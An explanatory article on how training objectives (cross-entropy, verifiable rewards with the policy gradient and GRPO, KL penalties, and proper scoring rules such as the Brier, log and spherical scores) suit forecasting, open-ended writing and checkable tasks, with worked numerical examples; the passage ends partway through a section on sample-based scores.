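# Matching training objectives to generative tasks: proper scoring rules, preferences and verifiable rewards

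## Three kinds of generative task and what a training objective does

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution. The distribution depends on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable values. To train the model, developers choose a quantity to increase (a reward) or decrease (a loss), called the training objective. They measure it on examples and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. Different objectives have different optima, so improving a model on one objective can make it worse at a task that needs another.

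### A language model as a distribution over outputs

A language model is a generative model of text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, and to write, it draws one of them, appends it and repeats. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

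$$P(x) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$$

For any prompt, the model defines a probability for every completion it could write. Given a question about the capital of Australia, it might put 0.9 on "Canberra", 0.08 on "Sydney" and the remaining 0.02 on all other completions. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the completion. The probabilities must sum to one, so training can make one completion more likely only by making others less likely.

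### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first and uses a huge body of existing text, most of it from the web. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. This is the cross-entropy loss, and it doesn't measure helpfulness or truth. The RLHF Book illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a string of dated entries that look like scraps of a web page. This is a reasonable continuation of web text but a poor answer.

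Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data. Instruction fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes only the text, to requests followed by good responses. Tülu 3 405B, an Allen Institute for AI model that went through this and later stages of training, completes the same opening with two tidy sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own completions instead of learning from a target text. Each completion is scored, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In preference-based fine-tuning, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker.

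Training stages vary a lot in size. According to The RLHF Book, the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made RLVR popular, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Reinforcement learning's share of computing has grown since, and leading models now go through many rounds of it. Several objectives therefore shape the same parameters, and the last of them may have little to do with a given user's task.

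### Three tasks

Some tasks call for a probability, such as the chance that it will rain in Oslo tomorrow, that a bill will pass, or that an answer is correct. A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Such forecasts are good if the events happen about 70% of the time, and if the forecaster can also tell likely events from unlikely ones. The usual training objective is a proper scoring rule, a formula that scores the stated probability once the outcome is known. Forecasters get the best expected score under such a rule by reporting the probability they actually believe.

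Other tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, a short story or a meeting summary, have many acceptable outputs and no answer key. People can still usually pick the better of two drafts, and preference-based fine-tuning uses these judgments. Variety matters in these tasks as well as quality, because a writer who asks for ten title ideas wants ten different ones.

Other tasks have answers that can be checked, such as sums, programs that must pass tests, and formal proofs. One correct output is enough, and any probability the model puts on wrong answers lowers its accuracy. The usual objective is a verifiable reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

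The kind of task depends on what the user will do with the output, not on the subject matter. A question about a patient's symptoms has a right answer, and on an exam it is a checkable problem. A doctor deciding what to test for may prefer several candidate diagnoses with a probability for each, which makes the same question a forecasting task.

### What would a perfect optimiser do?

A simple way to find out whether an objective suits a task is to ask what a model that maximised it perfectly would do. This separates faults in the objective itself from the many ways in which training can go wrong. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the answer shows the direction in which training moves a model rather than how the model will finally behave.

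Take a question with three candidate answers. On the information available, A is right with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. (It may help to imagine a thousand questions that look just like this one, with A correct in 500 of them, B in 300 and C in 200.) One model reproduces these probabilities and samples from them. It is right with probability

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38.

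Another model always answers A, and is right 50% of the time.

If the objective is a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the second model earns the highest possible average reward. A policy that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c earns 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c on average. Moving probability from B or C to A raises that average, so the maximum is at a = 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state that, in general, maximising expected reward puts all of the probability on the single best output, or on the best few if they tie. They stress that this is not a failure of exploration or of the reward. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences exactly.

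Cross-entropy ranks the two models in the opposite order. The model that samples has an average loss of 1.03, the lowest possible on these questions. The model that always answers A gives zero probability to something that happens half the time, so its loss is infinite. A model minimizes cross-entropy by reproducing the true probabilities.

Which model is better depends on the task. On an exam that accepts one answer, the model that always answers A is better, because it is right 50% of the time and the other model 38%. It is useless for a decision that depends on whether B is a realistic possibility, because its output is the same whether A is nearly certain or only slightly more likely than B. If a checker can examine several attempts, the other model is better, because two of its samples include the right answer 60% of the time and three samples 73% of the time, while repeated copies of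 A stay at 50%.

Anyone who has the full probabilities can pick the largest and get the 50%, but nobody can recover 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from a model that only ever answers A. This favours keeping the probabilities when the largest is easy to find, as it is with a one-word answer. It is harder with a long solution, because the same final answer is spread over countless different texts, and Korbak and colleagues note that the single most probable text is often of poor quality. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer works, but it multiplies the computation needed for every query. A developer who only wants correct answers therefore has a reason to train for them directly.

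### The policy gradient

A checker delivers its result only after the model has drawn all of its tokens, and calculus cannot pass back through a random draw. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on such tasks as a workaround for exactly this problem. The workaround is the policy gradient. In words: sample some completions, score them, and change the parameters so that completions with above-average scores become more probable and those with below-average scores less so. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book under its full title), derives several versions of the formula. For a single prompt with one reward per completion it is

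$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the expected reward and r(y) for the reward of completion y. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes y more probable. The baseline b is a typical reward for the prompt, and the advantage, r − b, sets the sign and size of the move. Subtracting b makes individual updates much less noisy, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the completion.

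The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of expected reward as an average. Expected reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all completions y, so its gradient is the sum of r(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π equals π∇ log π, this gradient is the average of r(y)∇ log π(y) over the model's own samples, which can be estimated by sampling. Pretraining uses the same ∇ log π term on text from a dataset, with every example counting positively. Here the model generates the text, and the advantage determines the size and sign of each sample's weight.

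If the policy gradient starts from the model that reproduces 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.38. Answer A's average reward is 0.5, which is 0.12 above the baseline, while B is 0.08 below it and C is 0.18 below. A may well be wrong on any single question, but over many questions the updates move probability from B and C to A. That raises the baseline towards 0.5, which puts B and C further below it. The updates don't settle until A has all the probability. The model was perfectly calibrated at the start (its probabilities matched the frequencies), and it loses that calibration without any mistake in the training, the data or the reward.

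### GRPO and the choice of baseline

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work with human feedback, trains an additional network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with that network. DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath work and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied it at larger scale to DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt the model writes a group of G completions, and the advantage of completion i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

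$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives this calculation for a verifier that returns 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts but not others.

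Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable because, as Lambert explains, it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all or nearly none of the answers are correct. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant without the division for this reason. But their variant gets a weaker signal from the hardest problems, where one lucky success out of many attempts may be the most useful result in the batch. Standard GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It usually includes a penalty, based on a measure of distance, for drifting away from the reference model, which is a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning began.

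### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, but its value depends on their order. Let P be a fair coin, with heads and tails at 0.5 each, and let Q give heads 0.9 and tails 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence with P first is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. With Q first it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The order matters most when an outcome is possible under one distribution and has zero probability under the other. If Q gives heads probability 1 and tails 0, the divergence is infinite with P first, because tails can occur under P but not under Q, and 0.69 with Q first.

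Cross-entropy training amounts to minimising the KL divergence with the data first and the model second, which heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything in the data. The penalty in reinforcement learning normally puts the policy first and the reference model second. This order penalises the policy fairly lightly for dropping most of what the reference model could write, but heavily for writing things the reference model would hardly ever write. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both orders on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and got better mathematics results with the policy first. The paper says this is probably because the other order keeps the outputs more varied than mathematical reasoning needs. For a task that does need variety, that would be a reason not to put the policy first.

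With the penalty in place the objective becomes expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, where β is a number that the developer chooses. The optimum is no longer a single output. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

The target distribution weights each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the policy to this target.

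In the running example, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we use each answer's average reward. The optimal probabilities are then 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17 with β = 1, and 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 with β = 0.1. The penalty preserves some variety, since B and C keep some probability in both cases. But it does not preserve calibration, because with β = 0.1 the model puts 91% on an answer that is right half the time.

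Researchers disagree about how to interpret this arrangement. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, and they credit the method's success to the penalty rather than to reward maximisation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the expected-reward objective itself, and argues that the penalty merely opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. The mathematics is the same in both accounts, and in both the result depends heavily on β. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models with verifiable rewards now remove the penalty altogether. That is defensible if the model only needs to produce a correct answer, but much less so if it will later have to write fiction or state how sure it is.

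| Task | Usual objective | What the optimum looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a probability | A proper scoring rule, such as the log score or the Brier score | The model reports the true probabilities: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the example |
| Writing where many outputs are acceptable | A reward for preferred outputs, minus a KL penalty | The reference model's distribution, tilted towards what people prefer; a smaller β leaves less variety |
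| Solving a problem with a checkable answer | A verifiable reward of 1 or 0, often with no KL penalty | All probability on the answer most likely to pass the check: always A in the example |

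## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and a formula will later grade the probability she states. If saying 90% would earn her a better average grade, she has a reason to say 90%, and her readers no longer learn what she believes. Meteorologists met this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first attempt at a scoring rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. John McCarthy stated the general idea clearly in 1956.

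Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and q the one she reports. Let S(q, y) be her loss, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is proper if, for every p and q,

$$p\,S(p,1) + (1-p)\,S(p,0) \;\le\; p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. A rule that gives every report a loss of zero is proper but useless, because it doesn't reward honesty. Many authors treat the score as a reward instead of a loss, which only reverses the inequality.

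This applies to a model in training whether or not it has beliefs. Its average loss under a strictly proper rule is lowest when the probability it outputs for each input equals the frequency of the event among cases with that input. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that this always holds only for strictly proper rules.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome. Wayne Sangster of the US National Weather Service wrote a short note on it, *Why the Brier Score Is a "Proper" Scoring System*, because somebody had asked him "Why square anything?" The answer takes one line of algebra. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − q)², and otherwise the loss is q², so the expected loss is

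$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q = p and positive for any other report, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1. Reporting 1 is worse than reporting 0.5 because 1 is further from 0.7.

Brier's score extends to several outcomes by adding up the squared differences for all of them. For a yes/no event, this sum is twice the figures above.

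### The log and spherical scores

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. The expected value of this loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from the true distribution to the reported one, so the log score is also strictly proper.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses betting to explain what the log score means in money. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a bookmaker offers even odds, as if the chance were 50%. A gambler who knows the true chance and wants the fastest long-run growth bets 40% of her money on heads at every toss. The logarithm of her money then grows by 0.08 per toss on average, which is exactly the gap between her expected log score and the bookmaker's.

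The spherical score comes from psychology and is a reward. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the whole list of reported probabilities, treated as an arrow:

$$S(q, i) = \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{q_1^2 + \dots + q_m^2}}.$$

Under the spherical scoring rule, the expected reward is the length of the vector of true probabilities times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the reported one. It is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction, and they are then identical because the probabilities in each must sum to one.

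### A plausible rule that rewards exaggeration

A simpler scheme pays the forecaster q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. This rewards exaggeration, even though she earns more the closer her forecast is to the outcome. If she believes the event has probability p, her expected payment is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When p is 0.7, this equals 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. She earns 0.58 on average if she honestly reports 0.7, and 0.70 if she reports 1.

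The table gives the expected result of four reports when the true probability is 0.7.

| Rule | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (loss) | 0.25 | **0.21** | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log (loss) | 0.69 | **0.61** | 0.76 | infinite |
| Spherical (reward) | 0.707 | **0.762** | 0.729 | 0.700 |
| Linear: q or 1 − q (reward) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | **0.70** |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against this linear score despite its intuitive appeal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that a recent reward for language models, which uses the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, isn't proper either.

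### Building a proper rule from a convex function

The Brier, log and spherical scores are members of an infinite family. Leonard Savage described it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version general enough to include the log score, which can be infinite. The recipe starts from any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, any curve that never bends downwards. The forecaster's report q picks out a point on the curve, and we draw the tangent there. Her reward is the height of the tangent at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't:

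$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this picture as perhaps the best way to think about proper scoring rules, and it makes the proof easy to visualize. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is a weighted average of the tangent's heights at 1 and 0, which equals its height at p. A convex curve lies on or above all of its tangents, so no report can earn more than G(p) in expectation. Reporting p earns exactly G(p), because the tangent then touches the curve at p. If the curve is strictly convex (it has no straight stretches), every other report earns less in expectation.

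If G(p) = −p(1 − p), the curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4 at q = 0.7, so the tangent there reaches −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.49 at p = 0. These are the negatives of the Brier losses, which are 0.3² if the event happens and 0.7² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.5, the relevant tangent is the one at 0.5, which is flat at height −0.25. At p = 0.7 it is 0.04 below the curve, which equals the (q − p)² from the earlier proof.

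The recipe also works in reverse, so every proper rule can be built from a convex curve, apart from some odd cases with infinite scores. For a fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in p. The best achievable expected reward at each p is the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

The gap between the curve and its tangent is the rule's divergence, the average score lost by reporting q when the true probability is p. It is the squared difference for the Brier score and the KL divergence for the log score. Savage showed that a symmetric divergence for yes/no forecasts must be a multiple of (q − p)². So the Brier score is essentially the only proper rule that penalizes saying 80% when the true probability is 70% as much as saying 70% when it is 80%. No proper rule has the absolute difference as its divergence, because its curve would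 need a kink at every point.

### A proper score as an average over decisions

People usually use probabilities to make decisions. For example, a council may have to choose each evening whether to grit the roads. If an icy, untreated road costs it nine times as much as a wasted trip, it should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. A council with different costs has a different threshold. In general, losses can be scaled so that a user with threshold t loses t by acting unnecessarily and 1 − t by failing to act when action was needed. That user does best to act when the probability is above t.

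One way to grade a forecaster is to add up what her reports would cost users with many different thresholds, giving each threshold t a weight w(t). If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q has failed to act. If it doesn't, everyone with a threshold below q has acted in vain. Her loss is therefore

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it happens}, \qquad \int_0^q t\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

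Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that this kind of comparison covers all proper scoring rules, subject to some continuity conditions that Gneiting and Raftery note. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, with penalties (1 − q)² and q². A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1, gives the log score. The rule is strictly proper when every range of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight, because then any misreport leads someone to a worse decision.

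In the earlier example, saying 0.5 instead of 0.7 misleads only users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. A user with threshold t in that range fails to act and loses 0.7 − t on average. Integrating these losses over the range with a weight of 2 gives 0.04 again.

| Rule | Convex function G(p) | Weight on threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −p(1 − p) | 2 everywhere |
| Log | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1/(t(1 − t)): heaviest near 0 and 1 |
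| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2): heaviest at 0.5 |
| 0/1 accuracy | The larger of p and 1 − p | All of it at 0.5 |

The rule in the last row is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of 0.5 the report falls, so reports of 51% and 99% get the same score.

Levinstein, writing in philosophy about the accuracy of beliefs, concludes from Schervish's theorem that a person who doesn't yet know which decisions a belief will inform can average over the possible ones, and that under natural assumptions the result is a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues use the same construction for language models. They start from a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above t. Averaging over t gives a proper reward for stated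 confidence.

### Calibration and resolution

A strictly proper score rewards calibration and also resolution (or discrimination), the ability to give different probabilities to cases that really do differ. The average loss under any proper rule splits accordingly:

average loss = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average divergence between each reported probability and the frequency of the event when that probability is reported. Resolution is the average divergence between those frequencies and the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the event. Uncertainty is the loss from always reporting the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

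Imagine 100 days, of which 40 look unsettled and 60 look settled. It rains on 28 of the unsettled days (70%) and 12 of the settled ones (20%), so the base rate is 40%. Four forecasters would get these Brier scores:

| Reports on unsettled and settled days | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| 70% and 20% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.180 |
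| 90% and 10% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.202 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.060 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.240 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but provides no information beyond what an almanac gives. Her expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, is zero, the same as that of the second forecaster, who can tell the two kinds of day apart. A model trained only on calibration error could therefore just predict the base rate. The third forecaster is overconfident but still scores better than the first, and her overconfidence is easy to correct because anyone with her record can read 90% as 70%. The fourth has the same knowledge of the weather but rounds each forecast to yes or no, and the loss from rounding exactly cancels the gain from that knowledge.

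Comparing scores across different sets of questions is risky because their uncertainty can differ. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, always saying 2% earns a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks far better than 0.18 but takes no skill. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score, which for the Brier score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's average loss to that of a reference forecast, such as always predicting the base rate.

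Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For a single rain forecast with a reference of 40%, the divisor is 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it doesn't, so the same error counts for more than twice as much on a dry day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 51%. This incentive shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows and the divisor varies less, so skill scores do little harm as summaries of a long record. They would be a poor training objective if applied to one question at a time.

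### Means, medians and most probable answers

Sometimes the user wants a single number instead of a distribution. A score can still reward an honest answer, but it also determines which number the forecaster should report. Suppose a parcel will be on time with probability 0.4, one day late with probability 0.3 and ten days late with probability 0.3. A forecaster graded on squared error should predict a delay of 3.3 days, the mean. If she is graded on absolute error, she should predict 1 day, the median. If she gets a point only for being exactly right, she should predict 0 days, the mode (the most probable value).

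Absolute error leads to the median because raising her prediction slightly reduces the error if the true value is above the prediction and increases it by the same amount if the true value is below. She should therefore keep raising it until both are equally likely. The linear rule failed because it is absolute error turned into a reward, and the median of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise is 1. Squared error elicits the mean, which is 0.7. A reward for 0/1 accuracy elicits the most probable answer, which is why a verifiable reward favoured always answering A in the earlier example with three candidate answers.

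Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) shows that an uninformed forecaster can outscore an informed one when the score doesn't match the quantity being forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared several forecasters. One knew the process behind the prices and predicted the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Absolute error favored the pessimist because the median, not the mean, minimizes its expected value. A forecaster who had the same information as the first but predicted the median had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting recommends either announcing the score beforehand or naming the feature wanted, such as the mean or median, and using a score that fits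 it.

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some score is optimised only by reporting that feature truthfully. Means, medians and other quantiles are elicitable. The variance is not elicitable on its own, although Waghmare and Ziegel note that the mean and variance are elicitable together. Conditional value-at-risk, which is popular in finance and measures the average loss in the worst cases, isn't elicitable either. Even scoring whole distributions is a weak check on how well they predict extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for a given distribution of a numerical outcome, another can have a nearly identical expected score but quite different tails.

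### Why strictly proper rules can disagree

All strictly proper scoring rules give the true distribution the best expected score, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 0.01%. The expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by 0.0016 for the first forecaster and 0.0001 for the second, so the second does better. Under the log score, the excess is 0.025 for the first and 0.036 for the second, so the first does better.

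Schervish's weights explain why the log and Brier scores can disagree about which error is worse. If the true probability is 1%, a report of 5% misleads people whose thresholds lie between 1% and 5%. A report of 0.01% misleads people whose thresholds lie between 0.01% and 1%, such as someone considering a cheap precaution against a disaster. The log score gives very low thresholds enormous weight, while the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score therefore seems better for rare catastrophes. For everyday decisions, however, it has the drawback that a forecast that is certain and wrong receives an infinite loss, so a single question can outweigh a long record.

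With three or more outcomes, the log score still depends only on the probability given to what happened, while the Brier score also depends on how the rest was divided. Suppose A happens, and two forecasters had both given it 0.5. One put the rest on B, and the other split it evenly between B and C. Their log scores are the same, but their Brier scores, summed over all outcomes, are 0.5 and 0.375. Gneiting and Raftery report a dispute over which approach is right. The statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability placed on or very near the true value should count, while atmospheric scientists wanted credit for near misses, which rules such as the continuous ranked probability score and the energy score provide.

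The choice of scoring rule matters in training because a model too small to represent the true probabilities can only approximate them, and the rule's divergence determines which approximation it learns. Tan and colleagues constructed strictly proper rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The language models they trained tended towards the error with the smaller penalty.

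### What the guarantee assumes

Propriety is defined by an average over outcomes, so applying a proper scoring rule requires observing them. In medical studies, some patients leave before the event being studied occurs, and researchers know only that it happened later, if at all. Waghmare and Ziegel report that several scores designed for such data turned out to be improper. If a question never resolves, forecasts for it can't be scored.

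The proof for the Brier score also held p fixed while q varied. This assumption is reasonable for rain, which doesn't depend on the forecast, but less reasonable for a bank run, which a published probability of 90% may cause. When p depends on q, the report with the best expected score isn't necessarily accurate.

For a proper scoring rule to encourage honest forecasts, the forecaster must care only about her expected score. A contest with one prize can break this condition. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the prize goes to whoever gets the better Brier score on that event. If both report 70%, they tie. If one reports 71% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. This greatly improves her chance of winning the prize, even though it makes her expected Brier score slightly worse.

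## Scoring rules for whole texts, images and weather fields

In the examples so far, a forecaster could write down a probability for every outcome, but nobody can do this for texts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of twenty tokens, and there are far more possible photographs or weather maps. Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model of such things only if they can compute it without listing all the outcomes.

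### Next-token prediction as a proper scoring rule

The log score depends only on the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. Statisticians call a rule with this property local. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites José Bernardo's proof that the log score is essentially the only rule that is both local and proper.

The reason is short. Suppose the reward is some function f of the probability given to the actual outcome. Moving a little probability from outcome j to outcome i changes the expected reward in proportion to p_i f′(q_i) − p_j f′(q_j). Honesty can be optimal only if this difference is zero when q = p, so p f′(p) must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, that requires f′(p) = A/p for some constant A, and f is then A log p plus a constant. (With two outcomes, each probability fixes the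 other, so the Brier score is local too.)

The logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum:

$$-\log P(x) = -\log P(x_1) - \log P(x_2 \mid x_1) - \log P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) - \cdots$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the text has a probability of 0.01, the product of the three. Its loss is 4.6, the sum of the token losses of 2.3, 1.6 and 0.7. Next-token pretraining minimises this sum, so it trains the model with a strictly proper scoring rule for whole texts, even though developers compute the loss one token at a time.

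The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the texts are. A model that reached it would be calibrated at every token, though preference-based fine-tuning can later undo this.

### The Brier and spherical scores, one token at a time

Written as a reward, the Brier score of a text is twice its probability minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible texts. The spherical score is the text's probability divided by the square root of the same sum. For texts of twenty tokens, that sum has 10⁹⁰ terms.

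Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each next-token prediction separately. A language model already computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, so the sum at each position has only tens of thousands of terms. Each score is best when the next-token probabilities are right, and if they are all right, so is their product, the probability of the whole text. The total score is therefore still strictly proper. Unlike log scores, however, Brier scores for the individual tokens don't add up to the score for the whole text.

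They compared the three losses on translation from English into German and French and on summarising news articles. Among models trained from scratch, those using the log score learned fastest and ended with the best results, followed by those using the spherical score and then the Brier score. They suspect that the training settings, taken from earlier work with the log score, favoured it, and that it also produces larger gradients early in training.

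A rough calculation supports the point about gradients. A language model computes a raw number for each token and converts them into probabilities. If an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens and the raw number for the correct token rises slightly, the log score changes by about 1 times that rise, the spherical score by 0.006 times and the Brier score by 0.00006 times. This matches the order of the results. Optimisers that rescale gradients make up for part of the difference.

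The alternative rules did better at fine-tuning models already trained with the log score. On English–German translation, BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, out of 100) rose from 27.6 to 28.0 with the Brier score and 28.1 with the spherical score. The gains were larger when Shao and colleagues used these losses to instruction-tune Meta's LLaMA-7B, averaging more than 3 BLEU points over four translation tasks. With the larger LLaMA-13B, the Brier score raised BLEU from 16.3 to 20.0 on Chinese–English translation but barely changed it on English–German. On a set of open-ended questions, the log score remained better for writing and role play.

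The log, Brier and spherical scores have the same optimum, so a model that had reached it would gain nothing from switching between them, but these models were far from it. In one experiment, fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score raised BLEU while the log score got much worse. The higher BLEU doesn't show that the model's probabilities became more accurate, because BLEU grades a single translation, found by searching for a text with high probability.

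The rules differ most in how they treat small probabilities. Shao and colleagues consider a target distribution over 100 labels, with 0.901 on one label and 0.001 on each of the others. If a model puts all its probability on the most likely label, its expected log score is infinitely bad, but its expected Brier reward falls only from 0.812 to 0.802. The Brier score therefore does little to stop a model from dropping unlikely labels. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had to add a logarithmic term for labels whose probability had fallen too low.

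### Scores that need only samples

Some models can't state a probability for their outputs at all. They turn random numbers into a weather map or an image, and developers can only draw samples from them. For forecasts of a single number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works with samples:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

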